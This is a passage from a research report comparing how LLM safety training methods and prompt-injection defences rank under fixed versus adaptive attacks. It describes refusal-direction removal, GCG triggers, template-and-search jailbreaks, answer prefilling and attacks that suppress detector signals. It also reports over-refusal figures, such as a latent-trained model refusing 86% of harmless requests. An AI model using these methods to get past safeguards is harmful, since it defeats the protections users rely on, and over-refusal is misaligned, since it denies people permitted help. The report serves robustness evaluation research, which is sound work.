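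Other experiments give the general idea more support. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace, so they trained Llama 2 7B to describe the topic, refuse, and then explain why. After the attack, this model still refused 92.7% of harmful questions, although only 89.1% of its answers were coherent. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports that, in a 1-billion-weight model, repetitive openings to refusals went with concentrated refusal features, and more varied openings could make the attack less effective. Both studies changed how refusals were worded, so neither shows that latent training weakens a model by concentrating refusal.

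Refusal can also involve more than one direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* and found them geometrically distinct. Pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on its behaviour, but some components of refusal remained after a direction was removed. An attack that removes one direction may therefore miss part of what makes a model refuse, and may miss more in some models than in others.

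### A worst-case re-analysis

The re-analysis in this subsection is this report's own. It uses only the rates and standard errors that Abbas and colleagues published.

The embedding model leads when each model is attacked with its own vector, but that result fails the consistency check because both borrowed vectors worked better on the embedding model. Its own vector left 38.08% of requests refused, compared with 24.04% for the supervised model's vector and 13.65% for the latent model's. The 38.08% therefore reflects a weak attack. The supervised model's own vector fails the same check, since the latent model's vector left the supervised model refusing about half as many requests. An attacker could realistically obtain the latent model's vector, because Llama 2 and the training code are both public.

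The vector may be weak because of how Abbas and colleagues extracted it. They compared layers but read the activity only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Arditi and colleagues also search over several token positions and keep the most effective vector. In Brugere and colleagues' undefended Llama-3.2-1B, moving the reading point by one token raised the harm score from 0.453 to 0.763.

A fairer comparison uses each model's lowest refusal rate under any vector tried on it, which is 16.92% for the latent model, 13.65% for the embedding model and 10.77% for the supervised model. Latent training again ranks first. The latent model's vector lowered refusal the most in all three models, so these rates all appear in the last column of the table of refusal rates.

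Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. If the two rates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The next table gives each gap in percentage points, with its size in standard errors in brackets. If the two models were equally robust, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

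| Comparison | Own vectors | Supervised model's vector | Latent model's vector (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding minus supervised | +17.7 (6.4) | +3.7 (1.4) | +2.9 (1.4) |
| Latent minus supervised | −3.5 (1.4) | +5.4 (2.1) | +6.2 (2.9) |
| Latent minus embedding | −21.2 (7.9) | +1.7 (0.6) | +3.3 (1.5) |

In the worst case, latent training beats the supervised baseline by more than chance would explain. Its lead over embedding training could easily be due to chance, and so could embedding training's lead over the baseline.

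The evidence for the reported reversal is also weaker than it looks. Abbas and colleagues write that the latent model did "notably worse" than the baseline when each model's own vector was used, but that gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The latent model is clearly behind the embedding model with own vectors, but not clearly ahead of it with borrowed ones. No pair of models swaps rank with a gap beyond chance under both kinds of vector. The latent model's result did clearly change, falling from 25.77% with the supervised model's vector to 16.92% with its own, a drop of 3.5 standard errors.

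These calculations treat the rates as independent, although all three models faced the same 520 requests. A paired test, which uses only the requests on which two models behaved differently, would probably be more sensitive. With their own vectors, for example, the supervised model refused 106 requests and the latent model refused 88. That gap would be statistically significant in a simple paired test if the two models differed on no more than 84 of the 520 requests, but checking this requires the raw data.

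The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. A second latent model, trained the same way from a different random start, might give different results.

### The attacker in this experiment

Every attack in the experiment requires access to the target's internal activity. In what Abbas and colleagues call "cross-model transfer", only the vector is transferred. The attacker still has to remove it from the target's internal activity, and anyone who can do that can usually compute the target's own vector too. Attackers who use a borrowed vector therefore differ from those who use the target's own much more in what they bother to find out than in what they can access. Neither attack is comparable to a transferred prompt, which needs no internal access.

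Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design latent adversarial training to stop an attacker with access to the hidden layers. They perturbed those layers only to prepare models for unforeseen failures, and they ran no jailbreak tests themselves. A developer could reasonably set Abbas and colleagues' ranking aside if it serves a model only through an interface, but not if it releases the weights.

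The set of vectors is also incomplete. Abbas and colleagues write that the latent model is more robust to vectors from both of the other methods, but they give no results for the embedding model's vector on the other two models. That vector was a weak attack even on the embedding model, so it would probably be weak on the others too. Still, the latent model would lose its worst-case lead if it refused fewer than 13.65% of requests with that vector removed.

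The experiment covers only one old model, Llama 2, and one kind of attack. Llama 2's results are also unusually sensitive to whether the test includes its default system prompt, a standing instruction that contains safety guidelines. When Arditi and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 22.6% of requests with the prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, a Chinese open model of the same size, it succeeded on 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without. The 57-point difference for Llama 2 is far larger than the largest gap between training methods in Abbas and colleagues' experiment.

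### Tests on newer models

Three other groups have tested refusal-direction attacks on newer models trained with latent adversarial training. All three were promoting their own defences, and none repeated the experiment exactly.

In 2024, before Abbas and colleagues published, Yu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 8B on 400 requests, attacking each version with vectors taken from that same version. The attack succeeded on 53.3% of requests against the original chat model, 50.8% after ordinary refusal training, 45.0% after latent training and 36.5% after embedding-space training. Embedding training beat latent training here too, by about 2.5 standard errors on the same rough calculation. But the latent model resisted the attack better than the original model, rather than worse. Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained the latent model, so it differed from the others in its training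 data as well as its method.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, came closest to a replication because they tried both a model's own vector and one taken from the original chat model. They also tested Llama 2 7B, though not with latent training. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. DeepRefusal, their own method, trains a model to refuse while parts of its refusal direction are missing.

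| Further training | Llama 3 8B, own vector | Llama 3 8B, borrowed | Llama 2 7B, own vector | Llama 2 7B, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | Same | 90.4% | Same |
| Refusal training | 83.5% | 70.8% | 73.3% | 20.7% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 77.7% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.0% | 87.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Circuit breakers | 1.2% | 48.0% | 66.0% | 7.9% |
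| DeepRefusal | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 0.0% |

The model with latent adversarial training did 5 points better than the original Llama 3 chat model with the borrowed vector, and about the same with its own. This resembles what remains of Abbas and colleagues' result after accounting for chance. In absolute terms, the training gave almost no protection with either vector.

The ranking of the two kinds of refusal training depends on which vector the attacker uses. The second kind adds examples in which the model must refuse after starting to give a harmful answer. On Llama 3, it did 5.8 points worse than plain refusal training when the attacker used the borrowed vector, and 5.8 points better when the attacker used the model's own vector. Both gaps are slightly over two standard errors, assuming about 500 requests per rate. On Llama 2, the ranking changed in the opposite direction, so we can't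 say that either method holds up better against a better-informed attacker.

Testing circuit breakers with only the model's own vector can be misleading. On Llama 3, that vector succeeded only 1.2% of the time, but the borrowed vector succeeded 48.0% of the time, a much larger failure of the consistency check than the embedding model's. Xie and colleagues note that circuit breakers partly replace refusal with suppression of harmful output. A vector computed from such a model may therefore capture little of the refusal mechanism that remains. On Llama 2, however, the model's own vector was by far the stronger attack, so a tester has to try both.

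Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest test, in November 2026, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, retraining each defence three times per model. They always computed the vector from the model under attack. When the attack simply removed the refusal direction, models with latent training had an average harm score of 0.436, only slightly below the 0.455 of undefended models. When the attack removed the direction and added an offset, they scored 0.043, compared with 0.462 for undefended models. Circuit breakers scored 0.281 and 0.286 in the same two tests, so latent training did worse than circuit breakers under the first attack and much better under the second. Both attacks used the same prompts and required the same access.

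Latent training's low harm came partly from refusing too much. On Llama-3.2-1B, its harm score was 0.003, but it also refused 86% of the harmless requests in the test. The study also gives reason for caution about developers' own results. ReFAT, Yu and colleagues' method, had cut the success rate on Llama 3 8B to 10.4% in their test. In Brugere and colleagues' test, its average harm score under plain removal was 0.643, worse than with no defence.

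In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the most effective attack on every model used a vector taken from the latent-trained model. None of the three groups tried such a vector on their other models, so the worst-case ranking of training methods on newer models is still unknown.

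## Comparisons using fixed, transferred and directly optimised prompts

Removing a refusal direction requires access to a model's internal activity, but most published comparisons of safety training use attack prompts. The attacker may copy existing prompts, develop them on a similar model or optimise them directly on the target.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, compared such cases with GCG, the automated white-box attack. GCG searches for a trigger, a short and usually meaningless string that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a harmful request. They tested 13 open models from 2023 and 2024. Six of the models (two Gemma, two Llama 2 chat and two Starling) had gone through preference optimisation for safety, and the other seven had not.

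The researchers chose 25 varied requests from AdvBench and searched for a single trigger that would work on all of them. For each model or group of models, they ran three searches of up to 24 hours each. Searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the 2023 study that introduced GCG. The researchers used Llama Guard, a Meta model, to classify the answers as harmful or harmless.

### Triggers transferred from other models

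Triggers developed on Vicuna and Guanaco, which lack preference training for safety, had an average effect close to zero on the attack success rate against the six preference-trained models. The triggers worked on some of the other models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred poorly to the preference-trained models.

Some of Starling's resistance may come from OpenChat-3.5-7B, the model its developers trained further to make it, rather than from preference training. The triggers also failed on OpenChat, which had no preference training for safety.

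Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, reported that its triggers transfer widely. Meade and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of that study on the same models, and they attributed the disagreement to the wider range of models in their own tests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a later study, still treats transfer as well established and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with its success. If such properties can predict which triggers will transfer, testers could select the most dangerous ones instead of using whichever ones they already have.

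A failed transfer is weak evidence that a model is robust. Meade and colleagues say that triggers that transfer to preference-trained models may exist, and that their results show only that they are hard to find reliably with GCG.

### Plain requests and optimised triggers

The researchers then examined models whose safety training was only supervised. They made one of these, DistilLlama2-7B, by training the raw Llama 2 7B model to imitate the answers of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Saferpaca-7B was trained on general instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and SelfAlign-7B on answers a raw model wrote under a few human guidelines. Vicuna and Koala were trained to imitate larger chatbots.

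With no attack at all, some of these models looked very safe. An earlier version of the study, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over five sets of requests:

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Preference | 0.00% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Supervised | 0.20% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference | 1.02% |
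| Saferpaca-7B | Supervised | 2.10% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Supervised | 4.81% |
| Vicuna-7B | Supervised | 12.02% |
| Koala-7B | Supervised | 20.41% |

DistilLlama2-7B gave one harmful answer (0.20%) and Starling gave six (1.02%), out of more than 400 requests. If the two models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The journal version also reports a lower average for DistilLlama2-7B than for Starling-7B-β. A developer who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that imitating a safe model is as good as preference training.

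Optimising triggers on each model gave very different results. After 100 steps of the search, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on the supervised models, including DistilLlama2-7B, but had not risen at all on Llama 2 7B chat or Starling-7B-β.

On the four supervised models that the researchers examined most closely, these triggers worked even better on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They also worked on other kinds of requests, such as requests for hate speech. An attacker would therefore need to run the search only once.

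The scores measure how much the trigger raises the success rate, so the worst possible score is lower for a model that is already unsafe without it. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of AdvBench requests with no trigger, so its score could not exceed 68 points.

Averaging over the three triggers can also make a model look safer than it is. For Llama 2 13B chat, the average rise was 4 points, but two of the three triggers failed on every request, so the third must have raised the rate by 12 points, or three requests out of 25. An attacker would use only the trigger that worked, which makes 12 points the more relevant figure.

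The results of these searches vary a lot from run to run. BEAST's developers reported a 95.0% success rate on Vicuna-7B for the requests used in the search. When Meade and colleagues ran BEAST three times, they got an average of 33.3% with a standard deviation of 25.2 points. Chance variation between searches could therefore change a model's place in a ranking.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the training method

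The preference-trained and supervised models have different developers, raw models and training data, as well as different training methods. Several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people attack a model so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

DistilLlama2-7B and Llama 2 7B chat are a closer match, because both started from the same raw model and DistilLlama2-7B was trained on the chat model's answers. It acquired the chat model's refusals but not its resistance to triggers. This is good evidence that copying a safe model's answers to ordinary conversations does not copy its robustness. It doesn't show that preference optimisation made the chat model robust, since Meta's training differed in other ways too.

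For the journal version, the researchers trained two versions of a raw model with 1.3 billion weights on the same Anthropic dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by DPO. GCG broke both equally quickly, with similar average success rates. This was the only comparison that changed just the training method, and it found no advantage for preference optimisation.

Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. If they are right, preference optimisation alone is not enough to make a model robust. Running the same comparison on a larger model would help settle the question.

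### Attacks fitted to each model

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, completely jailbroke the Llama 2 chat models. Their attack combines a handwritten template with a random search for a string to add to it. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so the attack is gray-box. For difficult requests, they started the search from strings that had already worked on easier ones. They allowed up to 10,000 steps per search and up to ten restarts, although one start was usually enough.

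The full attack succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests against each of the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 chat, according to GPT-4 as the judge. A separate comparison with GCG used another 100 requests, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

| Test | Supervised model | Preference-trained model | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | DistilLlama2-7B: 0.20% | Starling-7B-β: 1.02% | Near tie |
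| GCG, optimised on the model | Vicuna-13B: 80% | Llama 2 7B chat: 3% | Preference-trained model clearly ahead |
| Template, search and reused strings | Vicuna-13B: 89% | Llama 2 7B chat: 90% | Tie near saturation |

The first row uses different models, requests and judges from the other two, and Vicuna would not have tied with a preference-trained model on plain requests. The second and third rows are directly comparable, and they show that a 77-point lead under GCG disappeared when a better attack became available.

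GCG's 3% success rate on Llama 2 7B chat also fails the consistency check, because an attacker who saw only output probabilities succeeded on 90% of requests. Meade and colleagues describe preference-trained models as extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimised directly on them. This holds for GCG triggers but not for prompts in general.

The two studies' results also differ on transfer within the Llama 2 family. GCG triggers did not transfer between the 7B and 13B chat models, whereas strings from the random search transferred to some extent. But the attack budgets differed, since Meade and colleagues sought one trigger for 25 requests, while Andriushchenko and colleagues fitted a separate string to each request.

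The models tie at saturation, but they differ in how much effort it takes to get there. On the 50 AdvBench requests, the template alone succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-13B and never against Llama 2 7B chat. Adding the search raised the rate on Llama 2 to 50%, and reusing earlier strings raised it to 100%. A company that limits how often customers can query its model, or hides the output probabilities, might still benefit from the extra resistance.

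### A reversal as the attacker gains access

Among the models in the same study, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B come closest to a clear rank reversal. The researchers had refined their template on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so using it unchanged on another model is a transferred attack. The search that follows also uses the target's output probabilities. The study tested both models on the same 50 requests and used the same judge.

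| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Template from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 20% |
| Template and search on the target | 100% | 84% |
| Template, search and reused strings | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3 is more robust in the first row and less robust in the second. With 50 requests, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. A simpler judge that looks for set phrases gives 0% and 46% in the first row, and 98% and 86% in the second. The order still reverses, but chance could plausibly explain the second gap.

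This reversal is between two whole models, so it does not show which training method caused it. The models have different developers, and the researchers gave Llama 3 a system prompt with safety instructions but gave Gemma none.

Transferred attacks were even more misleading about two older commercial models. Prompts developed on GPT-4 succeeded on every request against Claude 3 Sonnet and on none against Claude 3 Opus. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which Anthropic's interface let customers do, and succeeded on every request against both models. They closed the gap without access to the weights or output probabilities.

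### R2D2 and training against one attack

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) introduced a standard set of jailbreak tests and R2D2, a 7B model adversarially trained against GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues quote the original success rates for R2D2 and other models. TAP refines PAIR by adding a tree-based search, and neither attack needs the target's weights.

| Attack | R2D2 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B chat |
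|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | 70% | 30% |
| PAIR | 48% | 53% | 15% |
| TAP | 61% | 63% | 14% |

R2D2 is the most robust of the three models under GCG, but under PAIR and TAP, Llama 2 is by far the most robust, and R2D2 is only slightly better than Mistral, which had little safety training. R2D2 also fails the consistency check by a wide margin, because TAP succeeded ten times as often as GCG with much less access to the model. R2D2 had learned to resist the attack used in its training, but little of that resistance carried over to prompts written in ordinary language.

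Andriushchenko and colleagues used their knowledge of this training to break R2D2. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts in which an odd string follows the request, so they wrote a second template with a different structure. They tried both templates on R2D2 and Llama 2 7B chat, with the same requests and judge.

| Attack | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B chat |
|---|---|---|
| First template, with search and reused strings | 12% | 100% |
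| Second template, without search | 90% | 0% |
| Most successful attack tried | 100% | 100% |

R2D2 and Llama 2 have the same worst-case score, but R2D2 would appear much more robust to a tester who used only the first attack and less robust to one who used only the second.

The second template required no search, so an attacker who knew how R2D2's developers had trained it could succeed more often with less computation. The same template did not work against Llama 2 until the researchers added a search, which raised the success rate to 76%. What an attacker gains from knowing a training method therefore depends on the method, and no single attack can represent an adaptive attacker when comparing models.

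Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that, without a mathematical proof, only a 100% attack success rate settles how robust a model is, because any lower rate might mean that the attack was weak. I think this is right, but it makes the methods hard to rank, because the most certain measurements are those at 100%, where all the methods tie. To separate the methods, a tester has to limit the attacker's budget or access, and the order may then depend on the limit.

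Rankings can also reverse when the attacker's access stays the same. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two families of attack that used only the ordinary interface, with the same number of attempts. One family broke a self-checking defence on 67 of 100 requests and a separate screening classifier on 13. The other broke the self-checking defence on 3 and the classifier on 16. Nearly all of the reversal came from the self-checking defence, since the classifier did about equally well against both families. Neither defence changes the model's weights, so this is not a comparison of safety training methods.

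### A comparison on 100 stored prompts

Researchers still compare new methods on stored attack prompts. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) proposes a way to strengthen refusal without further training. The method identifies the parts of a model that react to harmful words and the parts that push it towards refusing, then increases the weights through which these parts affect the residual stream. It still counts as a safety training method because it changes the weights.

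They compared the result with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training on 100 prompts containing GCG strings. The table gives safety rates, meaning the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmless, so higher is better. Unlike a refusal rate, a safety rate also counts nonsensical answers as successes for the defender.

| Version | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 44% |
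| Circuit breakers | 65% | 74% |
| Latent adversarial training | 100% | Not tested |
| Weight scaling | 99% | 87% |

On these prompts and with this judge, weight scaling did better than circuit breakers on both models. The gap on Llama 3 is far larger than chance would plausibly produce, and the gap on Mistral is about 2.4 standard errors if the two rates are treated as independent. Weight scaling and latent adversarial training differ by one prompt, which is too small a difference to rank them.

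The test can't show which method would do better against an attacker who has the defended model, because Chu and colleagues optimised the strings against the original models. For every defended version, the strings are transferred attacks. When the researchers reran GCG on their own edited models, the safety rate on Llama 3 barely changed, at 98%, but on Mistral it was 62%, compared with 87% on the stored prompts. Both edited models still did much better than the originals, which scored 77% and 36% in that round.

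The researchers did not run new attacks on the versions with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training. The 62% for weight scaling on Mistral is not comparable with the 74% for circuit breakers, because the circuit-breaker model faced only the old strings. Its safety rate might also fall under a new attack, perhaps by more than the rate for weight scaling did. Other researchers have retested circuit breakers with adaptive attacks, but how the two methods rank on Mistral remains unknown.

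Two of the stored-prompt results for the edited Mistral model also seem inconsistent. The model scored 87% in the main comparison but averaged 95.0% when the researchers repeated the test with five random seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.6 points, too small to explain the gap, so something else about the two tests probably differed.

The other odd result is that circuit breakers made Llama 3 less safe. A model with circuit breakers can start to comply before its answer breaks down, and Llama Guard may have marked some of these openings as harmful. Reading the answers would show whether it did. If it did, the 65% partly reflects how Llama Guard labels answers rather than how much help an attacker would get.

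Testing only against attacks also doesn't show whether a method makes the model less useful to ordinary users. Weight scaling raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that Mistral refused from 31.6% to 48.3%, but lowered it from 69.4% to 64.2% for Llama 2. The comparison with circuit breakers would be more informative if it included this refusal rate for both methods.

The study's most useful evidence about rank reversals comes from comparing two versions of its own method on Qwen3 4B. One version amplified only the parts of the model that detect harmful requests, while the other also amplified the parts involved in refusing. The fuller version had a higher safety rate on the stored GCG prompts (100% against 91%) but a lower one under ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a language model trained to write jailbreaks (29% against 50%). Both gaps are larger than chance would readily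 explain. The two versions started from the same model and differ only in which weights the researchers increased, so differences in base model or training data can't account for the reversal.

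## Published defences retested by attackers who adapt to them

Chu and colleagues tested circuit breakers only on old attack strings. Two other groups have attacked models with circuit breakers directly, and both got harmful answers to every request.

The developers of circuit breakers had already tested them with an embedding-space attack. In this white-box attack, the attacker directly adjusts the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input text inside the model, to elicit a harmful answer. The adjustments can be any size, so the embeddings need not correspond to real words. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests against Mistral 7B with circuit breakers and 9.6% against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, considered these rates suspiciously low because unlimited attacks of this kind had reached 100%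 in other fields. Athalye and colleagues also list an unlimited attack's failure to reach 100% as a warning sign for image classifiers.

Schwinn and Geisler replaced the search procedure, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that follows only the sign of each gradient. They also started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of repeated letters. Their third change was to sample 20 answers per request during the search and count a success if any was harmful.

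| Attack on models with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New search procedure and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes require nothing extra from the attacker, so the middle row is a fair correction of the developers' figures. In the last row, the attacker also gets 20 chances per request, which would help against almost any model.

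The full attack also succeeded on every request against Llama 2 7B chat, Vicuna 7B and a version of Mistral 7B without circuit breakers, so the models tie under it and the ranking is not reversed. Models with circuit breakers might still do better than the others under the weaker attack in the middle row, but Schwinn and Geisler report its results only for those models. They also call the attack unrealistically strong for testing closed models, since it needs access to the weights.

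### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers with ordinary text. Their attacker was a language model that proposed a prompt, received a score for the result and revised the prompt over five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions per request, and reinforcement learning updated its weights along the way. The attack was gray-box because the attacker had the methods section of the circuit-breaker paper and the score used the target's output probabilities.

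Nasr and colleagues released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It covers 12 defences and four families of attack: reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods, a search in which one language model rewrites promising texts while another scores them, and a competition among human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best.

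Only three of the 12 defences are safety training methods: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it in every case the researchers tried. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The other nine defences do not change the model's weights, and the automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. PIGuard did better than most, with an attack success rate of 71%.

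The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the defences, so the difference between 100% and 96% is not evidence that MetaSecAlign is more robust than circuit breakers.

One comparison in the appendix isolates a training method. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained further, and the researchers attacked both models on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, messages and travel bookings.

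| Model | Fixed injection | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |

The training gave a 30-point advantage against the fixed text. Against the search attack, the advantage was 4 points, or about three scenarios, which could easily be chance. The ranking is nominally unchanged, but the search attack succeeds nearly every time, which leaves little room to measure a difference.

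### What knowledge alone is worth

Most retests give the attacker a better algorithm, and usually more resources, as well as knowledge of the defence. The test of MELON on Llama 3.3 70B comes closest to changing only the attacker's knowledge.

The search attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how MELON works, specifically that it replaces the user's request with a dummy task during a second run. The uninformed attacker happened to find texts that worked only in the real run, while the informed one quickly learned to write texts that had a different effect during the dummy task. If both rates come from the same 80 scenarios, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors.

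On the same model, the search attack succeeded 61% of the time against PIGuard, 82% against Google's filter Model Armor, and 94% against the Protect AI filter. Among these four defences, MELON would rank second against the uninformed attacker, who succeeded 76% of the time, and last against the informed one, who succeeded 95% of the time. The comparison is rough because the attacker could see the filters' scores in every test, and the 6-point gap between MELON and Model Armor could be due to chance. But a tester who gave every attacker the same algorithm and budget could still get the order wrong by telling one of them less about the defence.

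### A defence whose developers had already tried an adaptive attack

JBShield, a jailbreak detector, checks the model's internal activity for two signals, one of harmful content and one of jailbreaking, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its developers attacked it with a version of GCG modified to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second. They reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B.

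In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) developed another white-box attack on the same model. It weakens the refusal direction and pushes the harmful-content signal below its threshold. It doesn't target the jailbreak signal, because suppressing one of the two is enough. Across five settings, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at most. Against the full version of JBShield, which also tries to correct the model's behaviour, it reached 30.7%.

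Simpler modifications of GCG had not beaten the detector consistently, and Derya and Sunar went through three versions before they had one that did. JBShield's developers had therefore honestly reported 0% from an attack aimed at their defence, but that figure was wrong as a measure of robustness. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. That is much better than JBShield's result after its retest, but like JBShield's original 0%, it comes from an attack written by the people who built the defence.

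### Seven injection defences under one protocol

He and colleagues did set out to compare defences, using the same attacks and test cases for each. The averages at the start of this report come from their study.

The table gives each defence's worst-case score, with its rank in brackets. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Spotlighting marks which text came from outside. DataSentinel checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task.

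| Defence | Qwen3-4B, fixed | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% (1) | 25.0% (1) | 9.3% (3) | 20.0% (2=) |
| PIGuard | 5.7% (2) | 50.0% (4=) | 3.1% (1) | 35.0% (7) |
| MELON | 6.0% (3) | 30.0% (3) | 6.4% (2) | 32.5% (6) |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% (4) | 27.5% (2) | 10.0% (4) | 10.0% (1) |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% (5) | 57.5% (7) | 15.7% (5) | 25.0% (4=) |
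| DataSentinel | 33.6% (6) | 50.0% (4=) | 23.1% (7) | 25.0% (4=) |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% (7) | 52.5% (6) | 19.3% (6) | 20.0% (2=) |

On Qwen3-4B, the average of these worst cases rises from 21.7% to 41.8%. The ranking changes moderately, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68 between the fixed and adaptive rankings. On Llama-3.1-8B the correlation is −0.45, so methods that ranked higher on the fixed texts tended to rank lower against adaptive attacks.

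Much of this reshuffling is probably noise. The adaptive tests used 40 cases per model, so one case is 2.5 points, and MetaSecAlign's lead over sandwiching on Qwen3-4B is a single case. The clearest reversal is between PIGuard and sandwiching. PIGuard is far ahead on the fixed texts for both models, but under adaptive attack it falls behind by 22.5 points on Qwen3-4B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. If the rates are independent, these gaps are 2.1 and 2.8 standard errors. This is one pair of 21, chosen after seeing the results, but it reverses in the same direction on both models.

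The adaptive attacks were also weaker than they appear. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because at least one of six older fixed texts had already worked on the undefended model, so an attacker who tried all six would have succeeded on every case. The best adaptive attack on the undefended models succeeded on only 57.5% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the adaptive attacks fail the consistency check badly. The true rates for the defended models are probably also higher than the measured ones, perhaps by different amounts. The most successful attack in the study was modelled on the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, but used 200 queries per case instead of 800.

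### Training methods on the same base model

MetaSecAlign is the only safety training method among those seven defences, and it stays at or near the top of the ranking on both models, while the defences that drop in the ranking are detectors.

While developing their own method, RETA, He and colleagues also trained several versions of Qwen3-4B. The versions differ in their training but faced the same fixed texts and the same search attack, so comparing them ranks the training methods alone. The fixed column averages results over five kinds of text.

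| Training of Qwen3-4B | Fixed texts | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on varied generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Imitation of safe answers, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Imitation of safe answers, without reasoning | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
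| None | 33.3% | 57.5% |

The six trained versions rank in nearly the same order under the fixed texts and the search attack, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Only MetaSecAlign and the version in the third row swap places, and they differ by less than a point under the fixed texts and by three cases under the search attack. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking of safety training methods can hold under a stronger attacker.

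The stable order comes from a favourable setting, though. Four of the six versions are steps on the way to RETA or alternatives that He and colleagues rejected, so large differences between them are to be expected. The study also included no attack aimed specifically at RETA's reasoning about the user's task. Although the order held, RETA's lead over MetaSecAlign grew from 0.6 points on the fixed texts to 17.5 under the search attack.

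One experiment also shows how adversarial training can go wrong. The researchers added attacks to the training data from an automated attacker that had settled on variations of two templates. The resulting model resisted the attacks in its training better, but the success rate of one family of attacks it had not seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model had learned to resist the templates, much as R2D2 had learned to resist GCG.

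### Why PIGuard's place varies between studies

PIGuard came last or near it in He and colleagues' adaptive tests, but Nasr and colleagues found it the most robust of the defences they added to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed injection | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
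| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |

The two rankings in this table agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74. Every defence was much weaker against adaptive attackers than against fixed attacks, but PIGuard ranked first in both cases.

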